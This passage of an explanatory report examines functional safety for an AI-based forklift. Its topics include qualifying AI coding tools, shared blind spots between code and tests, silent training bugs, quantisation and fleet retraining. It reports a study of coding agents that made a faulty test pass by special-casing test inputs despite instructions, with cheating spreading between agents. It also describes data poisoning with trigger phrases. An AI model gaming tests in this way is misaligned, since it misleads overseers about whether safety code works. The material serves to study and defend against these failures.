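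The best version of the monitor reached 0.704. An alarm based on the detector's own highest score in each frame reached 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of a high score.

| Share of bad frames caught | False alarms among good frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
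| 95% | 76% |

In 1,000 such frames, a monitor set to catch 95% of the bad ones would raise about 788 alarms, of which 145 would be correct. That is too many false alarms for a truck to brake at each one. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right, and the results support that caution. They used training and test scenes from the same collection of recordings, so the figures may overstate how well the monitor would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

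Results for recognising unfamiliar objects look far better. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method for detecting objects in laser scans that are outside the categories used in training. The method achieved an AUROC of 99.53% and wrongly flagged 1.43% of ordinary material when it caught 95% of the unfamiliar material.

These figures are less impressive than they seem because points from unfamiliar objects are rare. If a scan contained 100,000 ordinary points and 100 from an unfamiliar object, the method at that setting would correctly flag 95 of the unfamiliar points and wrongly flag 1,430 ordinary ones. Its average precision, which reflects how many of the flags are correct, was 74%. A simpler variant in the same comparison had an AUROC of 94.5% but an average precision of 2%, so a manufacturer who quoted only the AUROC could make a nearly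 useless alarm look excellent.

A high score for recognising unfamiliar objects also does not show that a system will brake when it should. Burton and Herd point out that it is hard to define which inputs are unfamiliar, and hard to show how much they contribute to the overall failure rate. Some unfamiliar objects are harmless, and detectors sometimes miss familiar ones. The detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* missed pedestrians significantly more often when their legs were together, as they often are when someone is standing still. An alarm for unfamiliar objects would probably not react to such a person.

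## What risks come from AI tools used to develop safety-related software?

An AI assistant that drafts the truck's braking code does not run on the truck, but its mistakes can remain in the delivered code. The assistant uses a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and program code. The model generates its answer piece by piece, randomly selecting each piece according to probabilities it calculates.

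Development tools can cause harm in two ways. Some can insert a defect. For example, a compiler may translate a correct line of source code into the wrong machine instructions. Others can only fail to reveal an existing defect, as when a test generator never places a person at exactly 4 metres, the one distance at which the code fails. A language model can do both, because engineers use the same model for several jobs.

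### What engineers ask AI to draft

An error in a requirement spreads furthest, since the code, the tests and the safety argument all build on it. The truck's specification requires the brakes to be gripping within half a second. If an AI assistant rewords this as "apply the brakes within half a second", a programmer may reasonably measure the half second only up to the brake command. If the brakes then take another 0.3 seconds to grip, the truck travels 0.6 metres further, more than half of its 1-metre margin.

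When an AI assistant drafts tests, it may take the expected results from the code instead of the specification, and the tests will then pass even where the code departs from the specification. When it drafts a safety case, it may cite a real test report that covers an earlier release, and the wording will not reveal the error.

Some products do several of these jobs. Computer&Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* describes an assistant from Neuron Automation that turns structured safety requirements into control code, generates test cases and helps with error analysis.

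### How the standards class development tools

Safety standards have long dealt with compilers and test tools through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be relied on for its task in a safety project. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a slide presentation for the 61508 Association, describes the three tool classes in the current software part of the IEC 61508 standard. AbsInt, a maker of code analysis tools, summarises the evidence for the upper two classes.

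| Class | Effect of a tool error | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable code | Text editor; requirements tool that generates no code | Reasons for choosing the tool |
| T2 | May leave a defect undiscovered | Test generator; static analyser | Also a specification of the tool's behaviour and limits |
| T3 | May put a defect into the product | Compiler | Also proof that the tool meets its specification, from past use or from validation |

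An assistant that drafts the braking code belongs in T3, and one that only drafts tests belongs in T2. An assistant that drafts requirements could be classed as T1, because the standard's examples for that class include requirements tools without code generation. When the current edition appeared in 2010, such tools stored requirements that people had written. A tool that now writes the requirements itself may still fall in T1 and so need no qualification. EL-Sayed had already criticised this class on other grounds, because the standard requires no risk analysis of T1 tools even where their errors would affect safety. He also objects that the evidence required for T2 and T3 tools does not increase with the SIL.

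Under the car standard, ISO 26262-8, engineers assess a tool by how it is used. They first ask whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected. If so, they judge how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. These two assessments determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while for TCL2 and TCL3 engineers choose among four methods, which EL-Sayed lists as confidence from use, validation of the tool, evaluation of how its makers developed it, and development to a safety standard. A tool that can do great damage may therefore be at TCL1 if later checks would very probably catch its errors.

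Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* notes that aviation has a separate document for tools, DO-330, with five qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool that could insert an error into the most critical aircraft software. Tools that could only miss an error fall into the two least strict levels. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for violations of stated properties, qualifying the program would require its developers to document its intended behaviour and limits, plan its verification, record and resolve its anomalies, and ensure that every project used the qualified version.

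The third edition of IEC 61508 moves towards the car standard's approach. The DPS entry for the software part mentions new requirements for these tools in an Annex H, which IEC (2025) marked as binding (normative) in its draft. In the version that EL-Sayed presented, the confidence a tool needs depends on what its errors can do, its safety impact (rated from 1 to 4), and where users would detect its errors. For a code generator with a safety impact of 2, the draft set no minimum confidence level if users detect errors directly in the tool's input or output. It required level 1 if they detect errors only in something derived from the output, and level 2 if they detect them in neither place. For a safety impact of 4, the required levels in these three cases were 1, 3 and 4.

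### A language model on somebody else's servers

Suppose the truck's manufacturer tries to qualify a language model as a T3 tool, but the provider runs the model on its own servers and updates it often.

1. The manufacturer must identify the version. CASS (2023), a guide for people who assess software against IEC 61508, requires configuration management for every tool and development environment that creates or tests the safety software. But a provider can change the model, its built-in instructions or the programs around it while the product name stays the same. Some providers let customers select a dated snapshot, which solves this problem until they withdraw it.

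2. The manufacturer needs a specification to test against. For a compiler, the definition of the programming language largely determines which translations are correct. A language model accepts any request in ordinary English, and no document says what the right answer to each would be.

3. Validation must then show that the tool meets its specification. Suppose that, for a certain request, the model writes faulty code once in 50 attempts because its output varies. A single test of that request would pass with a probability of 98%. If engineers later make the request 200 times, they should expect four faulty answers. Testers would have to repeat the request about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing one fault, and the result would apply only to that wording.

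4. The manufacturer could instead point to past use. In an example from EL-Sayed, developers justify a compiler by its success on many of their earlier projects. Language models rarely stay in service long enough. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business software company during a period in which three major models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. The company also switched its main coding tool, and its logs did not record which model a developer had used. That was no breach of duty for a firm selling business software, but an assessor following CASS could not accept it.

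5. Each update starts the process again, because IEC 61508-3 requires qualification of every new version. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that qualification is lengthy and expensive, while models advance rapidly. *ESBMC* describes the same strain for a conventional research tool, so frequent releases alone are enough to cause it.

6. Finally, CASS requires that a manufacturer be able to rebuild earlier versions of its software. This is less serious than it sounds, because engineers can store the generated code and recompile it without the model. What they may lose is the ability to reproduce a fault in the generator and find out which other files it affected.

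A manufacturer could avoid several of these problems by running a downloaded model on its own computers. Engineers could then keep the same version for as long as they needed it and make most of the variation in its output repeatable. According to Computer&Automation, the Neuron product supports both online and offline models. The specification would still be missing, however, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 would still have no requirements for Class III models, even in tools used only during development.

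The easier course for a manufacturer is to have people review and test the model's code, as they would a human programmer's, instead of qualifying the model as a tool. In the terms of ISO 26262-8, this is a claim that later checks will very probably catch the model's errors. The claim is reasonable, but it makes the safety argument depend entirely on review and testing.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

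Suppose the first draft of a program contains 1,000 defects. Review catches 90% of them and leaves 100. Testing catches 90% of those and leaves 10. This assumes the two checks are independent, meaning that tests are as likely to catch a defect the reviewer missed as any other defect.

Now suppose that 200 of the defects come from a misreading of the specification, and that the reviewer and the author of the tests share it. Neither check can catch these, because the code does exactly what both expect. The checks still catch 90% each of the other 800 and leave 8, so 208 defects remain. With N defects in total, H of them hidden by the misreading, and catch rates r for review and t for testing:

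remaining = H + (N − H)(1 − r)(1 − t)

Better checks of the same kind would hardly help. If both checks caught 99% of the visible defects, the first program would have 0.1 defects left on average, and the second would still have about 200. A third check by somebody who reads the specification correctly would help far more. Even if that person caught only half of the remaining defects, the number would fall from 208 to 104.

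The team could not detect the problem from the project's own records either. If reviewers and testers examined the original code separately, each group would find 720 defects, and 648 would appear on both lists. A common way to estimate the total, borrowed from wildlife counts, is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the overlap, which gives 720 × 720 / 648 = 800. The team would have found 792 different defects, so it would conclude that 8 remain.

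This is the main danger when one model writes both the code and the tests. The truck's specification, for example, does not define the point from which its 4 metres are measured. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres behind the tips of the forks, and the model's code measures from the camera. Its tests also place the simulated person 4 metres from the camera, so the brakes respond on time and every test passes. In the warehouse, the forks are only 2.5 metres from the person at that point. The truck travels 1 metre before the brakes grip and has 1.5 metres left, so the forks reach the person at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 metre per second.

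People can share a misreading too, and a single engineer writing both the code and the tests is a well-known risk, so functional safety practice has other people do the verification. A second session with the same model may be less independent than it looks, because both sessions have the same parameters and often the same prompt. A different model might help more, though it may share much of the first model's training data. The figure of 200 is only an illustration, and it is unknown how many of the 1,000 defects such a misreading would hide in a real project.

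### Defect rates in AI-written code

Most published defect rates come from software outside safety projects. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) reports that AI-generated code often contains bugs, and it cites three studies of security weaknesses. In one, an experiment, people with access to an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. The second found security weaknesses in 40% or more of the code that GitHub Copilot generated. The third found them in 24% to 29% of the AI-generated code it examined, which developers had added to open-source projects.

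The experiment used an early model, codex-davinci-002, and the two Copilot studies were also done when the tools were much weaker than they are now, so the rates should not be applied to current models. The rates also count only security weaknesses, which do not include errors such as measuring the 4 metres from the wrong place.

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), which is more relevant to the truck, checks code from five language models against MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems. This design is useful because a static analyser can check many of the rules automatically, but some violations are harmless, and code that obeys every rule can still implement the wrong requirement. A manufacturer would need to know how many dangerous defects remain after the whole process, including review and testing, and how that compares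 with human-written code for the same requirements, but none of these studies measures this.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

The claim that reviewers will catch a model's errors also assumes that they have time to look for them. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, their company's chief technology officer asked for the number of completed changes per engineer to double within a year. The study measured each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and compared it with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

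The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it attributed about 90% of changes to AI, based on its own labels. Total changes had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
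| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Taken together with the growth in volume, these shares mean that the number of changes without any human review rose roughly ninefold.

In the example with 1,000 defects, suppose human reviewers catch 90% of the defects in the changes they look at, and tests catch 90% of all remaining defects. About 20 defects would remain if humans reviewed 89% of changes, and about 39 if they reviewed 68%. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes the automated reviews catch no defects.

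He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss unnoticed defects, incidents in operation and code that is hard to maintain. A defect that matters once in 10,000 encounters could easily stay in the code for longer than the study lasted. The company might also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

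The study also doesn't show how safety-related code would fare. The company sells customer-support software to businesses and could let changes through without human review. A manufacturer working to IEC 61508 must verify each step and keep records of it. It could respond to a large number of AI drafts by slowing down. The relevant finding for such a firm may be that the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before, while writing about the same number of commented reviews. A process that counts signatures would record those approvals as completed reviews.

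Open-source projects show a weaker version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so differences between contributors may explain it better than AI assistance does.

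### Agents that force a test to pass

Tests can also lose their value when the AI works as an agent, meaning that it reads files, writes code and runs tests with little human direction. An agent told to make the tests pass can write code that recognises a particular test input and returns the expected answer, so the test result is no evidence that the code handles any other input correctly. For example, the truck's code might brake correctly only at the five distances in the test file.

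In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how this behaviour spreads. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

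When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

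In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission from workers running the same model and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a model can catch faults produced by another copy of itself, at least when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code. The result is weaker evidence that a model would catch a misreading it shares with the other copy, because the code would break no rule that either copy could point to. Rejecting the cheats also didn't stop cheating from spreading. Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves.

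Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the results do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary projects with correct tests. None of the code was safety-related, and no independent assessor reviewed it before it was accepted. It is unclear whether the same rates would appear under a SIL 2 development process, but Vaid's advice would suit one. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings about a faulty test reach the team before anything is accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated after such a warning when the record marked an earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it did not.

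### An untrusted generator with a trusted checker

The main reply to all these worries is that nobody needs to trust the model if a small, well-understood program can verify every output. The model can be opaque, changeable and often wrong, because the bad drafts will fail the check.

With machine-checked proofs, the generator supplies a proof in a formal language, and a checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Checking is routine even when finding the proof takes an enormous search. The checker can be short enough for a few people to read in full, and it rejects a wrong proof whether a person or a program wrote it.

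For program code, the generator can supply a proof along with the code, or a tool can search for errors directly. The program surveyed in *ESBMC* is a bounded model checker. Such a tool describes the program as a series of states s₀, s₁, … and builds one logical formula:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (the property fails in some sᵢ)

Here ∧ means "and". For the truck, the property might be that the controller issues the brake command within a set time after the detector reports a person within 4 metres. If a solver finds values that make the formula true, they describe a run in which the controller issues the brake command too late. If no such values exist, no run of up to k steps violates the property. This method covers every combination of distance and speed within its limits, rather than a sample of them as ordinary tests do.

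The approach also deals with most of the qualification problems. A checker can have a written specification, give the same answer each time and stay at one version for years, so the existing schemes suit it well. Qualifying it takes work, but the manufacturer can spread that work over many projects. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a project on producing evidence for software certification, makes the same argument for reusable tools in general. It adds that every use of such a tool also tests it, because a failure on any project is evidence against the general claim that the tool works.

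In practice the trusted part may be larger than the reply suggests. *ESBMC* explains that a checker needs models of the software libraries a program calls, and that these must be accurate enough to give meaningful results yet simple enough for the solver. An error in one of them can hide a defect. The compiler, the processor and the timing of the brakes also lie outside the proof unless engineers model them too. (Runtime supervisors apply a related idea to a component in operation.)

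### Whether the specification is right

Even a perfect checker shows only that the code satisfies the property somebody wrote down. If that property measures the 4 metres from the camera, the checker will accept the dangerous code and reject a version that measures from the forks. If the same model translates the English requirement into the formal property, the shared misreading would return, and the checker would prove that the code satisfies the wrong property. Checking might eliminate the 8 ordinary defects but would leave the 200.

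Shankar and colleagues use a division from aviation research that separates three claims: the developers have accurately captured the system's intent, the system is correct with respect to that intent, and anything extra in the system is harmless. Checkers are strongest on the second claim. The third matters for AI drafts because a model may add things nobody requested, such as a maintenance mode in which the truck ignores the detector. Code with that mode can pass the checker if the formal property covers only normal operation.

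The first claim is the hardest to automate. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes code that meets its specification from a system that is fit for its purpose, and argues that fitness depends largely on knowledge that people never write down. For example, a warehouse manager may know that staff walk close behind reversing trucks at the end of a shift. If no document records this, a language model is unlikely to include it in a requirement, and the checker can't check the code against it. The National Academies committee similarly says that software can satisfy requirements written in ordinary language and still not perform as anyone anticipated. Formal specifications are more precise, but many practitioners find them hard to write.

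Shaw also describes a failure that arose outside the checked code. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company had validated its last code release months earlier, and the July update contained only data. A truck's camera position and braking distance could be stored in a similar file. Checking the person detector itself poses a more basic problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "a person" in terms of pixels that a checker could use.

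Safety arguments have no equivalent of a proof checker either, because people must judge whether the evidence supports a claim about a real warehouse. Researchers have begun to use language models for this too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers models as reviewers of whole cases. When a model only raises objections for a human assessor to consider, its mistakes mainly waste the assessor's time. Letting a model's approval replace the assessor's is much riskier, particularly if the same model drafted the argument.

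A simple, cheap test can often reveal a wrong specification. For example, an engineer who has not seen the model's code or tests can put a dummy in the aisle, measure 4 metres from the tips of the forklift's forks with a tape, and drive the forklift towards the dummy.

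## How can software with no safety role make an AI component unsafe?

A fault in a script that prepares training images can change what the truck's person detector responds to, whereas the same fault in an ordinary office program would usually waste somebody's time. The script can have this effect because data essentially determine the behaviour of a machine learning component, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by experts from the aviation, rail and car industries.

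Thoroughly testing the finished model catches many faults, but it works poorly when the same software processed both the training and test images, because a fault in that software can distort the model and the test in the same way.

### Collecting and labelling images

Before training, programs record images on trucks, select and resize them, and pass them to annotators, who draw a box around each person shown. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels among the errors that can damage an object detector.

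Suppose the labelling tool discards every box marked "partly hidden" when it exports the labels. A worker partly hidden behind a pallet then counts as background in the training images, and the model learns to ignore such people. If the test labels come from the same export, the test scores a missed worker as correct and a detected one as a false alarm, so the model gets a better result the more thoroughly it has learned the error.

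Missing images have a similar effect. If the recorder stops saving whenever the truck brakes hard, the training and test sets will both lack images of close encounters with people.

Two programs that each work properly can also cause a fault if they handle data differently. For example, image libraries store colours in different orders. If the training script reads red first and the truck's software reads blue first, an orange vest in the aisle will be blue in the images the model receives. A laboratory test that uses the training script will not detect the mismatch.

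### Same data, same settings, different model

Training starts from random parameters and shuffles the images, so two runs with the same data and settings produce different models. Engineers can repeat the random choices by fixing a starting number, called a seed.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained image classifiers 16 times each under identical conditions. For one small network, accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%, even after they excluded runs that had plainly failed. They then fixed every random seed for a larger network, and accuracy still varied by 2.9 percentage points. The remaining variation came from the software and hardware. Parallel processors add numbers in an order that varies, and because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The software libraries also time several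 versions of an operation at the start of a run and choose the fastest, which may differ between runs.

Accuracy on individual categories varied far more than average accuracy. With all seeds fixed, the share of camels recognised ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% across the 16 models. Those percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the category was probably small, which exaggerates such swings. Pham and colleagues also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know or were unsure that software and hardware alone could cause variation.

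Newer measurements show less variation between runs. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments 100 times each, changing only the seed. *Order Matters* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) report a few repeated runs of object detectors, which are closer to the truck's model.

| Source | Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
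| Pham and colleagues | Image classifier, seeds fixed | 16 | 77.3% to 80.2% correct |
| Coakley and Gundersen | Small image classifier | 100 | Mean 91.19% correct, range 1.18 points |
| *Order Matters* | Four object detectors | 3 each | Standard deviation 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision |
| *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* | Street-scene detector | 5 | 51.46 ± 0.82 points of mean average precision |

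The amount of training explains part of the difference. The results for Coakley and Gundersen's small classifier were spread over 11 points after 10 passes through the data, and over 1.18 points after 200 passes. Unusually poor runs still occurred, on average about one in 100 for image classifiers and nearly three in 100 for models that forecast time series. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

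However, the newer figures are all averages over every category, and an average would have hidden the camels. A manufacturer could retrain the truck's detector, find the same overall accuracy to within a tenth of a point, and not notice that the new model misses crouching workers twice as often. The variation does no harm if engineers test the particular model they ship, since a certificate covers one version, but it becomes dangerous when they assume nothing has changed and reuse the old test results.

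### Bugs that raise no alarm

Some faults in training software stop the run with an error message. Silent bugs let it finish and produce a wrong result.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied the part of PyTorch that translates models into faster code. Over one year, 57 of PyTorch's 296 high-priority bug reports concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs without a crash or warning. They examined 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. Five leading test tools together caught only 33.8% of the bugs in the study's benchmark. One such bug kept an industrial language model from learning properly.

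Large training runs also use software that divides the work among many processors. A checking tool in *TTrace* (2025) detected 11 known silent bugs in such software and found 3 new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. Some of these bugs gave an operation outdated or wrongly scaled numbers.

*torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a model before training. Of 27 real silent bugs from two published collections, the tool could not reach 21 because they were in the training loop, the data pipeline or the framework. One bug shuffled the images and labels independently, and another lost data in transfers between processors. Both collections are small, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

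A test of the finished detector would expose the independent shuffling at once, because the model would be guessing. Lost data are harder to notice. If the training run loses a few images in every hundred, the model may be half a point less accurate, well within the 1.18-point range between fault-free runs. The engineers have no correctly trained copy for comparison, so they would probably conclude that the task is hard.

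### Letting a program choose the model

Engineers often leave the size and structure of a network to a search program, which trains many candidates, scores each on a set of images and keeps the best. The program is ordinary software, but its scoring rule determines which detector the truck gets. If the rule counts all misses equally, the program can select a candidate that detects standing workers very well but crouching ones poorly.

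The search also tends to make the selected candidate's reported miss rate too low. Suppose 200 candidates all have a true miss rate of 0.5%, and the program tests each on 10,000 images of people. A typical candidate misses about 50. If the candidates' misses were independent, the luckiest of the 200 would miss only about 32, and the program would select it and report a miss rate of 0.32%. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the effect smaller. In principle, engineers can easily correct for this by running a final test on images that the search program has never used. This fails if they restart the search after a disappointing result and reuse those images for the next final test.

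### Conversion to the truck's chip

The trained model usually stores each parameter as a 32-bit number. To fit the model on a small processor, a converter uses quantisation, which replaces these with 8-bit numbers that can take only 256 values. The converter runs a few hundred sample images through the model to find the range that the 256 values must cover, a step called calibration.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) compared the decisions of five published models before and after conversion. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. With 8-bit numbers, one converter changed 4.07% of an image classifier's decisions on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the converted version corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. Two 8-bit versions made with the same converter, but calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed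 on 3.44% of images.

Other conversions failed visibly. The same mobile network lost 9 to 84 points of accuracy, depending on the converter. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes an object detector that returned no detections after quantisation because it stored coordinates and scores together, with a single scale for both. If coordinates run from 0 to 640 and scores from 0 to 1, the 256 available levels are about 2.5 apart, so every score rounds to zero. Any test of the converted model would reveal this failure, but not a test of the original.

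The processor can also change a model's output. In *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026), pairs of chips running the same 8-bit model agreed on between 958 and 1,000 of 1,000 images, depending on how each chip's software did integer arithmetic. A test on an office computer may therefore not hold for the truck. Converting the model can also introduce bugs. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports a model that still produced detections but lost 3.24 points. Its developers attribute the loss to a porting bug, probably two programs resampling images by different conventions.

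Compression may do the most harm where data are scarce. In *CropCop* (2026), a compressed classifier of plant diseases lost 0.05 points in overall accuracy, but categories with fewer than 100 training images lost an average of 2.56 points on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The second figure is uncertain because several categories had only 7 to 30 test images. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) provides similar evidence for models that are small from the start. Of the images that either the smallest or the largest model got wrong, as few as 35% were misclassified by both, and the small models did worst on the hardest categories.

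Rane offers a practical check in which engineers pick the 200 images on which the original model's top two answers are closest, then compare the original and converted models' decisions on those images. The check flagged all 40 image-model versions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions and raised no false alarms on the exact conversions. The tests used desktop processors rather than phone chips, and classifiers rather than detectors. For the truck, the equivalent images would show people whose scores are just above the braking threshold.

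### A service that retrains from the fleet

The National Academies report argues that systems in open surroundings need continual retraining on newly collected examples. A manufacturer might therefore run a cloud service that gathers images from all its trucks and trains an improved detector every month. The service can produce a bad model the first time it runs, which is a separate problem from behaviour that keeps changing after approval.

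Trucks cannot upload every image, so a program selects which ones to send. Suppose it uploads those in which the current detector found a person. If the fleet encounters 1,000 crouching workers in a month and the detector misses 20% of them, the service receives 800 images of crouching workers but not the 200 the detector missed, which would be the most useful for training. The current detector's miss rate for crouching workers is zero on these uploads. A new model trained on them will look nearly as good, and the problem will appear to have disappeared in the monthly report.

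Using the old model to label the new images would make the problem worse, because any person it missed would be labelled "no person". Uploading images at random, regardless of the detector's output, would avoid the bias, but many of the images would show empty aisles.

### Poisoned data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. These might be images of people wearing a certain logo, labelled "no person". The model could then work normally for everyone else but ignore anyone wearing the logo, which acts as a trigger. TR 5469 warns that attackers design such manipulation to get past local testing. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so they never activate the behaviour.

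In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that adding about 250 documents to the training data was enough to teach a language model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for all four model sizes they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A common assumption had been that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large training sets safer.

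The warning against relying on dilution may apply to the truck's detector, but the figure of 250 does not, because the detector learns from labelled images and has a different task. If 250 poisoned images were enough in a training set of one million, an inspector who checked 1,000 images at random would have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one of them. An attacker would probably find it harder to gain access, because a manufacturer that records its own images controls them better than anyone controls the public web. Purchased image collections, downloaded base models and fleet uploads weaken that control.

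A labelling mistake can have the same result. If one team labels workers in a particular hooded coat as equipment, the coat becomes a trigger. TR 5469 suggests removing parts of the network that normal images barely activate, then lightly retraining the network on data the manufacturer has protected locally. This may weaken a trigger, but it changes the model again, so engineers would have to repeat their tests.

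### Treating training as a production line

Factories have long used process failure mode and effects analysis (process FMEA) to find how production can spoil a product. Engineers go through the steps, ask how each could go wrong, and trace the effect on the finished item. Clause 11.5.3 of TR 5469 proposes applying this method to offline training, to find and eliminate "possible sources of bias and limitation". It lists no failure modes, but the preceding clause recommends finding them with guide words, as chemical plants do. Applied to labelling, the word "less" suggests missing boxes, and "late" suggests labels that describe an old warehouse layout.

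In a common version of the method, analysts rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. The three rows below show invented ratings for the truck's detector.

| Step | What goes wrong | Effect in the aisle | Rating | Added check | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The export drops boxes marked "partly hidden" | Truck misses workers behind low pallets | 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 | A second team labels a sample of raw images with another tool | 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 |
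| Training | The image loader skips night-shift files in an unfamiliar format | Truck misses people in dim light | 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 | A program counts images per shift before and after loading | 10 × 3 × 1 = 30 |
| Conversion | Engineers calibrate with day-shift images only | Decisions change for workers who stand out poorly | 10 × 5 × 7 = 350 | Engineers compare both versions on borderline images, on the truck's chip | 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 |

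Severity is 10 throughout because a missed person could die, whatever checks are made on the data. The labelling fault scores 9 for detection because the existing test uses the same export and would almost certainly pass. A second tool lowers this score to 3 because the two sets of labels would differ wherever a box was lost. The checks don't change the frequency because they find the faults but don't prevent them.

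The products only rank the problems, so a rating of 360 does not mean three times the risk of 120. The frequency ratings are guesses, because few companies keep records for a labelling tool comparable to a car plant's count of rejected parts. The method also depends on which problems the team can imagine. Its main benefit for the truck is probably the fix in the second row, where one afternoon's work on a counting program removes a fault that months of driving tests might miss.

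### Software that runs beside the brakes

Other non-safety software runs on the finished truck. The braking controller may share a computer with a map display and a program that reports battery levels. Engineers must show that these programs cannot interfere with the controller, which they do by separating the programs' memory, execution time and communication from the controller's.

A faulty program could overwrite the memory that holds the braking distance. Hardware memory protection can block this, and so can a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several separate ones. TR 5469 gives a hypervisor as an example of the separation required at usage level D. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 new memory errors in three AI training frameworks, some of which let code write outside its allotted memory on a graphics processor without any error message. If a display's model and the person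 detector shared the processor's memory, such a write could alter the detector's calculations.

A program can also occupy the processor for too long. If the map display delayed the braking controller by a quarter of a second, the truck would travel another half metre, which is half of its margin. Giving each program a fixed time slot prevents this. The controller can also use checksums to detect damaged messages and counters to detect missing ones, and it can brake if no message arrives within a time limit.

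None of these measures examines whether a message is true. Suppose the map software includes a learned model that estimates from camera images how hard the truck can brake on the floor ahead, and the braking controller uses the estimate a to set its braking distance:

braking distance = v²/2a + 1 metre of delay + 1 metre of margin

At 2 metres per second, the distance is 4 metres on a dry floor (a = 1) and 6 metres on a wet one (a = 0.5). Suppose the model mistakes a wet floor for a dry one. Its message arrives on time, undamaged and within the permitted range. The truck begins braking 4 metres from a worker and travels 1 metre before the brakes grip. With 3 metres left, it reaches the worker at √(2² − 2 × 0.5 × 3) = 1 metre per second.

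The truck hit somebody even though the segregation worked. Once the controller uses the floor model's estimate to decide when to brake, the model is part of the safety function, and level D is no longer the right classification for it. The manufacturer can either develop the model as part of the safety function or have the controller always assume a wet floor and accept the earlier braking.

### Qualify the chain or assess the product?

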